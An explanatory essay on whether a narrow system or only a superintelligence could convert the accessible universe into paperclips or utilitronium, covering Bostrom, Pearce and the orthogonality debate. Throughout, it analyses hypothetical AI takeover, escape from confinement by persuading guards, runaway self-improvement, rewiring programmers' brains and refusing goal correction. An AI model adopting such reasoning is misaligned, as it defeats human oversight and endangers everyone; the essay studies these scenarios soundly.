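# Does Converting the Accessible Universe into One Substance Require Superintelligence, or Only a Narrow System?

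## What is the claim, and what does "narrow" mean in it?

Universe-scale conversion is a hypothetical event in which a machine or civilisation turns most of the matter and energy within its reach into one chosen product. Writers on AI risk use it as a thought experiment about a powerful system with a badly chosen goal. Some moral philosophers discuss it because it might follow from the theory that we should produce as much happiness as possible. The agent in these discussions is usually a superintelligence, roughly a mind far better than ours at nearly everything. The British philosopher David Pearce and some others have argued that a narrow, single-minded system could carry out the conversion. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "narrow" means, and the argument conflates three senses of the word.

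The accessible universe is the part that something leaving Earth today could still reach. It is limited because space is expanding, and sufficiently distant galaxies recede so fast that nothing leaving now could ever arrive, even at the speed of light. It is smaller than the observable universe, because telescopes pick up old light from galaxies that are now out of reach, and it shrinks as time passes. Even so, nearly all of it lies outside our own galaxy.

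### Paperclips and utilitronium

The best-known product is the paperclip. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined well-meaning programmers who mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of making paperclips. The superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. A paperclip maximiser is any hypothetical AI whose only final goal (the thing it pursues for its own sake) is to make as many paperclips as possible.

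It is unclear who first thought of the example. *Squiggle Maximizer*, a wiki entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, credits the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with the first mention, on the Extropians mailing list. An older LessWrong entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, credits Bostrom. Yudkowsky's earliest known post on the subject dates from March 2003. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that summer but presumably wrote it some months earlier, so the dates don't settle who was first. The two men also meant different things by the example. In Bostrom's version, the programmers specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant an AI whose internal processes settle on a goal that nobody gave it and that looks arbitrary to a human observer. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) recounts an older, similar example attributed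 to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, turns the whole solar system into a computer to do so.

Utilitronium, the product that interests moral philosophers, is hypothetical matter arranged to yield the most pleasure or welfare per unit. Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* uses the word more loosely, for fairly uniform matter optimised for whatever the converting agent values, so a paperclip maximiser's utilitronium is paperclips. EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces the related term "hedonium" to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman and reserves it for pleasurable experience. Utilitronium can also cover other things a utilitarian might value, such as satisfied preferences. The two words are interchangeable for the question of what it takes to make the substance.

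According to the Alignment Forum entry, no uniform arrangement of matter would be best for more complex values. An agent that valued friendship, art and variety would have no reason to fill space with copies of one thing. Conversion into a single substance therefore suggests that the agent has a simple goal, but it doesn't show how clever the agent must be.

### Two questions, and the conditions attached to them

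Could anything less than a superintelligence convert the accessible universe into one substance? And could a narrow system do it without help from anything more capable?

If a narrow system is sufficient, superintelligence is unnecessary, provided that "narrow" rules out superintelligence (in one common use of the word, it does not). But superintelligence could be unnecessary even if no narrow system were sufficient. Suppose that several billion people of ordinary ability, given enough centuries, could settle and rebuild every galaxy they could reach. They would not need superintelligence, but perhaps no narrow machine could do the same. So even a good argument that humans could do it is not by itself an argument for Pearce's conclusion.

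Whether a system is sufficient also depends on its circumstances. A machine that could rebuild an empty galaxy might fail on a planet whose inhabitants can switch it off. The easiest circumstances are those of a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making order. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a singleton as internally coordinated and without opponents. A world government or a single AI could be one. The definition sets no minimum level of intelligence, so how little a singleton needs to know is a separate question from how much it takes to become one, and the two answers may be very different.

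### Why superintelligence has to be general

Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence, which Menezes quotes, covers any mind that greatly outdoes human thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". His similar 2003 definition lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. He used it to exclude Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it was good only at chess. He also excluded corporations and the scientific community. They achieve things no individual could, but he thought them too loosely integrated to count as intellects, and they do worse than a single person in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

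Breadth is part of the definition because Bostrom's argument about power depends on it. He expected a superintelligence to speed up every branch of technology, and his list of likely inventions included weapons able to disarm a nuclear state and spacecraft that reproduce themselves. He also thought it might escape confinement by persuading its guards. No single skill covers weapons design, spacecraft and persuasion. Bostrom allowed that "specialized superintelligences", which think only about a restricted set of problems, might be feasible, but he set them aside, though much of the present question concerns them. He treated the general kind separately because it could form its own plans and act on its own initiative, which makes it more like an agent than a tool.

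Wilks (2019), in a lecture critical of Bostrom, notes that Bostrom himself concedes the definition is vague. "Greatly" and "virtually all" leave room for argument, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adds that an agent could be superintelligent without reasoning well about means and ends in every domain. So a system with a serious blind spot might still qualify. The vagueness matters to someone trying to work out in advance which machines could cover the Earth with their own infrastructure, because they have to know which abilities the word includes. It matters less to the victims, since such machines would kill us under any definition. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, compares the situation to a forest fire, which burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry.

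Popular accounts obscure what "narrow" means by ranking AI systems on a single scale. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* describes the usual story, in which narrow AI is inferior to humans, general AI matches them and superintelligence exceeds them. That sequence confuses how many things a system can do with how well it does them. Today's best chess programs play far better than any human, but they are too narrow to count as superintelligence. A machine with the abilities of an average office worker would be general, but it wouldn't be a superintelligence either, because it wouldn't exceed human ability.

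### Three senses of "narrow"

A system can be narrow in the sense that it pursues a single final goal, however broad its abilities. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, which LessWrong describes as an artificial general intelligence that improves its own intelligence because a smarter machine makes more paperclips. It can do physics and engineering, and presumably diplomacy, all in pursuit of that one goal.

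If "narrow" means single-minded, the claim that a narrow system could convert the accessible universe is nearly trivial. The paperclip maximiser of the original story is both single-minded and superintelligent, so anyone who accepts the story already accepts the claim. The claim is also compatible with the view that only a superintelligence could do it.

The claim is not wholly trivial because it depends on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom put forward in 2012. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. It concerns which agents are possible in principle, and Bostrom notes that it does not establish how easy any of them would be to build. He also allows exceptions, since a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complicated motives, but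 making paperclips is too simple a motive for that exception to apply. Pearce denies that a mind with full understanding could keep such a goal, so readers who agree with him will find even this version of the claim contentious.

A single goal also does very little by itself. The older LessWrong entry describes a paperclip maximiser with roughly human intelligence, which might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or begin to manufacture them, all things a small business could do. Some single goals are also limited in scope. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and it would have no obvious use for other galaxies. Conversion requires both an open-ended goal and the ability to act on it, and the dispute is about the ability.

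Narrow competence means performing well only on a limited set of tasks, as a chess engine does. No one thinks a chess engine could convert the universe, so a defender of the claim needs a system with more skills than that but fewer than a superintelligence, which raises the question of how many more.

One suggestion on LessWrong is that paperclipping could happen without very high general intelligence, through some "relatively narrow-domain trick". "Narrow" here describes the trick, not the system that performs it, which is "borderline AGI". That system also operates in a society that other AIs already largely run, so much of the work of automating the world is done before it arrives.

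The chapter summary in *Superintelligence 8* contains a different idea, that a system strong in a few areas could use those skills to acquire others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacked. This is a serious possibility, so narrow competence is a plausible starting point, but such a system would no longer be narrow by the time it was taking over anything.

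In the discussion under the same summary, one commenter imagined a trading program that never learns to do anything but place buy and sell orders, yet trades well enough to acquire a large share of the world's assets. Another replied that the world would first shut the stock markets, or make people appear in person and sign on paper. The exchange is informal, but the reply seems right within its limits. The program is unbeatable only under rules that other people maintain, and it can't adapt if they change them. That dependence is the strongest general reason to doubt that narrow competence is enough, at least while anyone is around to object.

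The word "narrow" is also ambiguous. A machine could excel at mining, materials science, spacecraft design and military strategy but be unable to follow a joke or write a letter of condolence. It would be narrow in the sense that it couldn't do most of what humans do, yet it would also be the most versatile machine anyone has ever built. If conversion takes a dozen hard and dissimilar skills, some people will call a system with exactly those skills narrow and others will call it general, even if they agree on every fact about it. It is more useful to ask which tasks the conversion involves and whether one limited set of abilities covers them.

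In the remaining sense, a narrow system is one that does not understand what its goal means to any conscious being. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) imagines a machine with no feelings, running on an ordinary digital computer of enormous power, that someone has programmed to convert the world's matter and energy into utilitronium or its opposite, "dolorium". It would do either "without the slightest insight into the significance of what it was doing". Such a machine could be very good or very bad at most things. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, and his 2003 paper leaves open whether an artificial intellect has any inner life, so this machine could be a superintelligence under his definition, though not under Pearce's stricter one.

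So two people can seem to disagree when they don't. One says the task requires superintelligence, meaning great and general ability. The other says a narrow system would be enough, meaning a machine with no idea what pleasure is. Both could be describing the same machine. These meanings are easy to confuse because familiar examples have all three properties together. A chess engine has one aim, one skill and, as far as anyone can tell, no notion of what losing feels like.

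### What the two-way question leaves out

Asking whether the agent is a superintelligence or a narrow system passes over at least two other candidates.

One possibility is a large number of human-level systems working together. Bostrom observed that artificial minds are software, so once the first exists, an extra copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it. A billion copies of a competent engineer would be too general in their abilities to call "narrow", yet no single copy would be superintelligent. Whether the group as a whole would be superintelligent is partly a matter of definition. It might fail the 2003 test for the same reason that corporations do, but the 2014 book counts a collective as a form of superintelligence if its combined performance far exceeds anything that exists today. Whatever we call the group, it could divide up the research and continue for as long as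 the hardware lasted. If it could do the job, then superintelligence and a narrow system are not the only options.

The other candidate is a general system that builds a narrow one and releases it. The narrow system is usually a self-replicating probe, also called a von Neumann probe after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how a machine could in principle build a copy of itself. The probe travels to another star, mines the local material, makes more probes and sends them on. If each one makes two, forty generations produce about a trillion. Travel time then limits how fast they spread, since no probe can outrun light. Each probe might be able to do little more than navigate, dig and assemble from a stored design. Creating that design is what takes intelligence, and a superintelligence could do it, or a human civilisation with enough time. Pearce writes that a wave of utilitronium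 spreading through space would be the product of "an advanced civilisation".

In a case like that, a narrow system carries out the conversion, but something general was still needed to make it happen. Whether a narrow system is enough therefore depends on whether the question covers only the machine in the asteroid belt or also the events that put it there. A narrow probe also has a weakness that a general agent might not share. Once its builder is gone or out of range, nobody would notice if its copies began to differ from the original. A probe that can only follow its instructions has to keep them intact across an enormous number of copies to avoid goal drift, which is a change in what a system or its copies pursue. Goal drift can come from copying errors, selection for copies that spread faster, or deliberate redesign.

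## Why did David Pearce hold that a narrow system could do it?

The insentient machine takes up only a few sentences of *The Biointelligence Explosion*, in a discussion of whether a superintelligent being would have to be kind. Pearce wasn't trying to work out what it takes to rebuild a galaxy. He expected superintelligence to come from people who rewrite their own genes with the help of computers, and he doubted that computers would ever achieve it alone. His point about the machine is hard to follow without knowing what he thought a real superintelligence would be like.

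### Full-spectrum superintelligence

Pearce complains that "intelligence" has come to mean whatever IQ tests measure, which he thinks is only one part of intelligence. He calls a mind that has every part a "full-spectrum superintelligence". He gives a provisional list of six requirements for such a mind, most of which involve conscious experience.

Bostrom's definition concerns only performance. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom, Fitch adds abilities such as learning, coping with uncertainty and calculating probabilities, and perhaps taking in sensory data and reasoning intuitively.

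| Pearce's requirement | What it involves | Needed for Bostrom's superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding and world-simulation | Scattered processing joins up into single experienced objects, within a nearly real-time model of the surroundings | The model, yes; the experience, no |
| A self | There is one subject who is intelligent, rather than a bundle of programs | No |
| Perspective-taking | It can follow what others believe, hope and intend | Yes, as skill at predicting and persuading people |
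| A measure of importance | It can tell what matters from what is trivial | No; it can have almost any goal |
| Command of many states of consciousness | It can solve problems in dreams, drug states, echolocation and states that nobody has yet experienced | Only if this is one of the "domains of interest" |
| Formal intelligence | It is good at mathematics, language, patterns and rules | Yes |

Pearce thinks faster computers clearly help with formal intelligence, but he is much less sure they help with the rest of intelligence. His main reason is the binding problem. When a red ball rolls past, your brain processes its colour, shape and motion in different places, yet you experience one ball, and nobody knows how. Pearce conjectures that brains create this unity through quantum effects that conventional computers can't reproduce, so no such computer will ever be conscious in more than a trivial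 way.

Pearce admits that most AI researchers would find this idiosyncratic at best. The physicist Max Tegmark has estimated that quantum states of the relevant kind would fall apart in a warm brain within about a ten-trillionth of a second. Pearce replies that no experiment has yet shown that time to be too short to matter. The case of the insentient machine doesn't depend on the physics, however, because it needs only the weaker assumption that a powerful computer could lack experience.

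### From understanding agony to caring about it

An obvious objection to the idea that understanding makes a mind kind is that clever sociopaths know their victims suffer and don't care. Pearce answers that a mind can represent suffering more or less fully. A sociopath may predict a victim's behavior very well without representing what the pain is like for the victim. On Pearce's account, mattering is part of what agony is, so anyone who thinks another person's agony doesn't matter misunderstands it.

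His model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people who see someone else hurt feel something like the same pain themselves. A full-spectrum superintelligence would have a far more powerful version of this ability, so it would avoid hurting you wantonly for the same reason you avoid holding your own hand in a fire.

Pearce defended this view against Yudkowsky in comments on LessWrong, which he collected in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014). Yudkowsky's position, as Pearce quotes it, was that a paperclip maximiser could grasp your first-person perspective without being moved by it. Pearce compared this to saying that a man building a perpetual-motion machine could grasp the second law of thermodynamics, when a man who really grasped it would have stopped.

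He also imagined using electrodes and conditioning to turn a person into a paperclip fanatic. An intelligent fanatic would eventually learn that paperclips seemed precious to him only because of signals from his brain's pleasure and pain centres, and that drugs blocking those signals would end the obsession. The badness of agony doesn't depend on anything else in this way.

These replies don't settle the matter. Someone who feels another's pain has a reason to make the feeling stop, but he could do that by leaving the room or switching off his ability to feel it. Pearce points out that drugs can produce bliss without desire, and desire without pleasure. If feeling and motivation can occur separately, a mind might know exactly what a state is like and still do nothing about it. Pearce also concedes that a paperclip maximiser that felt superhuman anguish over missing paperclips would be entitled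 to put its own anguish first.

Even if Pearce is wrong that full understanding makes a mind care, the claim about narrow systems still holds. More kinds of mind would then be willing to turn us into paperclips, and the insentient kind would still be among them.

### The argument in steps

Pearce calls his machine a "zombie Hyper-Autist", though "insentient optimiser" describes it better. In philosophy, a zombie behaves like a conscious being but feels nothing. Pearce adapts a clinical term for autism in "Hyper-Autist" to mean intelligence with no grasp of minds.

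He never numbers his steps, but they run roughly as follows.

1. The world contains first-person facts, such as what agony is like for whoever is in it.
2. Anyone who represents another being's agony adequately cares about it.
3. A full-spectrum superintelligence represents all such facts adequately, so it could not wantonly harm anyone.
4. A conventional computer has no experiences and can't represent first-person facts, so it can neither know nor care what it does to anyone.
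5. People could still give it a formal goal, such as making utilitronium or dolorium.
6. If the computer were powerful enough, it could achieve that goal without understanding it.
7. So something other than a full-spectrum superintelligence could carry out the conversion.

The first five steps appear in the essay in some form, but Pearce doesn't argue for the sixth. He stipulates that the computer is "ultrapowerful" and says that it might be programmed to convert matter, but a programmer can only make it try. The argument shows that a machine can pursue a goal without knowing what pleasure and pain are like, but not how much else it must know to succeed.

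Pearce made a similar remark on LessWrong. He thought a "Cow Satan", apparently a being that would understand the suffering of cows perfectly and torment them anyway, was impossible. But "alas", he added, one can imagine "narrow" superintelligences that turn cows and humans into paperclips, or worse, dolorium, without understanding what this means for the victims.

By "narrow", which he put in quotation marks, Pearce meant lacking understanding. He was describing "superintelligences", not anything like a chess engine. He wasn't consistent about that term, however. Elsewhere in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* he doubts that a paperclip maximiser ignorant of pleasure and pain would be superintelligent at all, and wonders whether it would be "just polymorphic malware", malicious software that keeps altering its own code.

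### How much depends on the definition

If the insentient optimiser has every ability Bostrom's definition covers and lacks only consciousness, it is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and its success would not show whether a lesser machine could do the job. Pearce's conclusion would then be true mainly because his standard for superintelligence is so demanding that a machine could outthink the whole human race and still not meet it.

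Suppose instead that the optimiser also lacks the practical abilities that Pearce thinks depend on consciousness. His claim is then much more interesting, because the machine really would fall short of Bostrom's standard. But the same essay contains several reasons to expect such a machine to fail:

- Pearce writes that intelligent agency is impossible without a nearly real-time simulation of one's surroundings, and he thinks conventional computers are very bad at this in open terrain. He compares AlphaDog, a clumsy walking robot of the period, with a bumblebee, whose brain is the size of a sesame seed. A machine that can't keep up with a bee in a meadow is unlikely to mine asteroids.
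- He expects humans to outwit a conventional AI that has gone rogue. Such a machine can't see things from our side, so it would have to work out our behaviour from the physics of our brains, and he says that those calculations would take longer than the age of the universe. People can also falsify a prediction by reacting to it.
- He says that formal intelligence, the only kind the optimiser clearly has, is necessary but "not sufficient" for a civilisation that can reach the stars.
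- He denies that a digital computer has a self or a mind to improve. If he is right, a limited machine couldn't make up for its limits by upgrading itself.

Some of these reasons are weak. Conventional computers have since driven taxis through city traffic for many millions of miles, so navigating an open environment doesn't seem to require conscious experience. Pearce granted that statistics can predict much of human behaviour, though fallibly, without using the physics of the brain. He also thought it safest to stay agnostic about whether robots would ever match people at navigating or at working out what others are thinking.

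But setting Pearce's doubts aside weakens his conclusion. Each ability we restore to the insentient optimiser makes it more like Bostrom's superintelligence, and so weaker evidence that anything less than superintelligence would be enough.

### Who supplies the goal

Pearce's wording, that a machine "might be programmed" to make utilitronium, implies that a programmer chose utilitronium over dolorium. Pearce doesn't say who designed the equipment for making either. His wording allows for two possibilities: the machine could carry out only the last step of a long project by people who knew a great deal, or it could have worked out everything except the goal.

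Pearce called the scenario "at least a notional risk", but he worried more about people than about machines. He thought idealists were more likely than misanthropes to wipe out humanity, and he warned that humans could use narrow AI for their own manipulative purposes.

In his LessWrong comments, Pearce combines the two worries. He asks whether an "innocent" classical utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain, might build a confined AI that rapidly improves itself and sets off the conversion. He might regard AI researchers with that philosophy as a severe existential risk if he thought such a runaway likely and didn't want to become utilitronium. The AI he describes might feel nothing, but it isn't limited in ability, since the whole danger comes from its making itself vastly more capable than its builder intended.

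### The utilitronium shockwave

Pearce calls the conversion the utilitronium shockwave, an expanding front that leaves utilitronium behind it. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, he describes self-replicating probes that spread the process at or close to the speed of light, first across our galaxy, then through the local cluster of galaxies and the supercluster beyond. He suspects that cosmic expansion would make going further infeasible, but notes that cosmology is in flux. In the 2012 essay, the wave crosses "our Hubble volume", a much larger region within which galaxies recede from us more slowly than light.

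Here the agent acts knowingly and deliberately. In Pearce's account, classical utilitarianism may oblige us to launch the wave. A utilitarian who gives future pleasure the same weight as present pleasure can't dismiss the project just because it is centuries or millennia away, so if it is technically possible, they seem obliged to work towards it.

Where he describes the wave in the essay as the work of an advanced civilisation, Pearce adds that idealised superintelligences might conceivably have to launch one. He suggests that spreading supremely valuable experiences on a cosmological scale is one possible criterion of full-spectrum superintelligence. Yet a few sections earlier, he holds that a machine with no insight could bring about the same event.

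The passages don't strictly contradict each other, because who would choose the conversion and who could carry it out are separate questions. A full-spectrum superintelligence might choose utilitronium because it understood pleasure, while an insentient optimiser would make it because somebody had told it to. Pearce thinks only an insentient agent would make paperclips or dolorium, apart from his odd exception for a paperclip maximiser in anguish. A civilisation could also choose the conversion and leave probes that understand nothing to carry it out.

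The probes at the edge of the wave may have to be different from the utilitronium they leave behind, because utilitronium couldn't spread itself. Pearce holds that uniform bliss is inconsistent with intelligent agency, since an intelligent system has to respond differently to good and bad news, and a substance that feels equally wonderful whatever happens has no reason to choose one action over another. He also distinguishes the wave from wireheading, the direct stimulation of one's own reward circuits. A wirehead has no ambition to convert anyone else, and Pearce expects those who turn inwards to lose out to those who look for unoccupied territory.

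Pearce suggests a compromise in which the wave could start outside the region where people or their descendants live, leaving ordinary, though much happier, minds in a universe otherwise made of utilitronium. He thinks most people would object to this no more than to the conversion of an anonymous rock on the far side of the moon. A fixed boundary around our region would be easy to program. The task would be harder if the probes also had to spare any other minds they came across, because they would have to recognise them, and on Pearce's view an insentient machine has no concept of a mind.

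### Finding the recipe and copying it

An engineer can specify a paperclip with a drawing, a few dimensions and a grade of steel, and a machine can check each clip with a gauge, but nobody could write an equivalent specification for utilitronium. Pearce says its nature is as obscure as dolorium's. Some of what we don't know is ordinary neuroscience. He locates pure pleasure in two "hedonic hotspots" in the brain, each about a cubic centimetre, but no one knows the molecular signature of bliss in the cells there.

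Existing research shows how easily the recipe for utilitronium could go wrong. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found areas of the brain that rats would work hard to have stimulated, which became known as pleasure centres. Pearce explains on LessWrong that researchers now think stimulating the dopamine system in this way causes a frenzy of anticipation rather than happiness. A civilisation that had based its utilitronium on the earlier view might have filled the galaxy with matter that felt craving instead of pleasure.

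Opioids act more directly on pleasure, but their effect depends on where they act. Remifentanil, a drug that acts on the same receptors as heroin, can make people feel worse.

The recipe also depends on questions that no experiment would answer. Pearce asks whether a few planet-sized minds in sublime ecstasy would be better than the largest possible number of tiny, mildly blissful units. He considers the best arrangement an open question even for a convinced classical utilitarian. Building the minds would have little in common with building the units.

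Uniform bliss might not stay blissful. In a commentary printed after Pearce's chapter, the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh argued that permanent, universal happiness would become drudgery. Pearce thinks utilitronium sounds monotonous to us but "presumably" feels sublime from the inside. Neither of them can check, and utilitronium couldn't report what it felt.

If Pearce is right about consciousness, the insentient optimiser could never find the recipe by itself. He argues that a digital computer can't work out which physical states go with which experiences, because it has no experiences to match them with. Conscious investigators would have to do that research first. Even if he is wrong, and an insentient machine could learn enough from brain scans and people's reports, it would still need great scientific skill. It would also need a theory that held for matter unlike any brain, since it would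 get no reports from a substance that couldn't speak.

Copying is a different task, because once somebody has written the recipe down as an arrangement of atoms, a machine can follow it without understanding what it is for, much as a photocopier can reproduce a mathematical proof. The manufacturing might be extremely difficult, but the difficulty would lie in chemistry and engineering, as with any other complicated material. The most defensible version of Pearce's claim is that a system that understands nothing about pleasure might fill galaxies with utilitronium if someone else had already found out what utilitronium is.

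Paperclips are a better test than utilitronium of how little intelligence conversion requires, because there is hardly anything left to discover about how to make them. The remaining difficulty is building the machinery and overcoming opposition. If utilitronium has to produce pleasure, making it also requires finding out how matter can do so, which may be harder than anything else in the project. But an optimiser that got this wrong could still convert the whole accessible universe without producing any pleasure.

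## Can a system be too limited to question its goal and still be capable enough?

Pearce used a theory of consciousness to argue that a mind with full understanding would refuse to make paperclips. Other critics reach a similar conclusion without such a theory, arguing that a system clever enough to remake the universe would be clever enough to see that filling it with paperclips is absurd. If they are right, any system that kept such a goal must be limited in some way, and that limitation might also stop it from achieving very much.

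### Too clever to make the mistake

In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker considers an AI that turns all the matter in the reachable universe into paperclips. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they make the unlikely assumption that designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume that a machine brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains would misunderstand its instructions. Pinker holds that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is intelligence itself, not an extra part that engineers might forget to install. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him calling a machine that pursued one goal and ignored all others "artificially stupid".

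Pinker's claim about people's caution is plausible, since testing might well catch a crude paperclip maximiser. His claim about the machine is harder to defend, partly because of what he says elsewhere in the same essay. Against those who fear that a clever machine would want to dominate us, he argues that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is different from wanting something. If so, a machine could also be smart without wanting what we want. A system with one final goal has no other final goals to balance against it. It would still have to trade steel against fuel and speed against safety, but it could always choose the option that would produce more paperclips.

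In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore (2014) attacks several similar scenarios. In one, a machine built to make people happy forces everyone onto a dopamine drip. In another, from Yudkowsky, programmers train an AI to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people, and it fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had objected that this scenario assumes an AI intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

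Loosemore thinks the scenarios depend on a hidden assumption, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Under this doctrine, once the machine reaches a conclusion, it can't consider that its reasoning went wrong, even when its engineers tell it so. Yet a capable machine would know that it makes mistakes. Its abstract concepts have fuzzy edges and its probabilities contain errors. It also has to cut searches short, and the answer can depend on where it stops. Loosemore expects such a machine to notice that this knowledge conflicts with its rigidity, and to redesign itself to take much more context into account.

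One can extend his argument. A machine that couldn't recognise a mistake when someone pointed it out would presumably misjudge ore deposits and rocket engines too. Misreading its instructions so badly would suggest it was bad at nearly everything, and it would be unlikely to spread far from where it started.

This is a good objection if the machine is trying to do what its programmers meant and has misunderstood them, but it doesn't apply if the machine's goal really is smiley faces. In that case, its programmers made an error when they trained it, but the machine itself has made none. It could agree with everything they say about what they intended and still have no reason to treat this as a correction, because its goal was never a belief about their intentions.

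Loosemore replies that designers could add "checking code", which compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they want. Yudkowsky had worried that a machine designed to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they approved. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay, Loosemore asks why the machine would do this before asking permission, when the purpose of the code is to make it ask. He thinks Yudkowsky has assumed that efficiency outranks every other consideration, a choice designers needn't make. That may be right, and it is a reason to build machines with checking code, but it doesn't show that a machine without the code would be stupid.

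### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, offer a more careful version of the objection. They reduce the usual case for AI takeover to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis).

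The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each.

In the first premise it means general intelligence, the human kind and more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching given ends. The standard mathematical model of instrumental intelligence is an agent that maximises expected utility. For each action *a* that is open to it, the agent calculates

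EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U is how much the agent values it. It then takes the action with the highest total. Greater intelligence improves the probabilities and the search for good actions. U comes from outside, and in the usual designs nothing ever revises it.

An argument whose central term changes meaning is invalid, so Müller and Cannon try using one meaning throughout.

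If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might come to see it as a waste of a life. A mind that greatly surpassed us in virtually every domain should be able to do the same. Anyone who denies this has to say that such a mind couldn't reflect on its goals, could but wouldn't, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the revision. Müller and Cannon reply that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revision, so anyone who claims that a superintelligence wouldn't do so needs a substantial new argument. Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the thesis would be true only of the instrumental part.

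Both premises could be about instrumental intelligence. DeepMind's program AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that more computing power would help it win. Müller and Cannon describe this as moving to a wider frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A machine that could widen the frame in this way would have something very like general intelligence, and they see no reason why it wouldn't also question whether its goal was worth pursuing.

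To show how arbitrary the stopping point seems, they imagine a much-improved "AlphaGo+++". In the usual story, this machine can work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or kill all humans to improve its chances of winning. Yet it apparently can't reach the thought that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Müller and Cannon consider two ways to defend the takeover argument. The first is to say that no goal is better than any other, so the machine could not find a better one by reflecting. They answer that nobody who makes the argument has stated or justified that assumption. The second is to say that the machine might see what is right but have no motive to do it. They accept that this is possible, but they think it needs its own defence and that anyone who adopted it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

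### Häggström's reply

The usual answer to such critics is that greater intelligence helps a system pursue its goals but doesn't give it new ones. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, connect this answer to the philosopher David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and can't produce them. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, uses the answer against the dilemma, arguing that both premises need only instrumental intelligence.

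He begins with the four possibilities that Müller and Cannon listed. He rejects the idea that a superintelligence couldn't reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do any thinking that we can. He also rejects the idea that it would adopt a new goal and not act on it, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal, since the answer may depend on its design. The remaining question is whether reflection would ever change the goal.

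Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only criterion for comparing the two is its current one, the number of paperclips. Switching would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might read the maximiser's code and threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser switches to preserving ecosystems, while promising to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser then rewrites its own goal, because that leads to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses such cases to argue against a strong form of the thesis, which holds that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment. The cases don't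 refute the weak form, which holds that nearly every pairing is possible in some environment. A paperclip maximiser with no powerful rivals would not face such a threat.

Häggström then distinguishes two senses in which AlphaGo+++ supposedly can't have certain thoughts. It might be unable to consider whether a claim is true, or it might consider the claim and not accept it. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether killing everyone would be bad. But intelligence also involves rejecting what is false, so a more intelligent mind is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad, provided the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means "increases suffering" or "breaks the Ten Commandments", the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway, because its goal mentions neither.

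This seems to me to be the part of the reply that works best against the charge of arbitrariness.

A Go machine has a reason to think about its power supply, because a power cut would make it lose games. It would need some standard other than winning to ask whether Go is worth playing, and nobody has given it one. The general in Müller and Cannon's example has the same limit. She gives up a battle to win the war, but in the example she never asks whether the war is worth winning.

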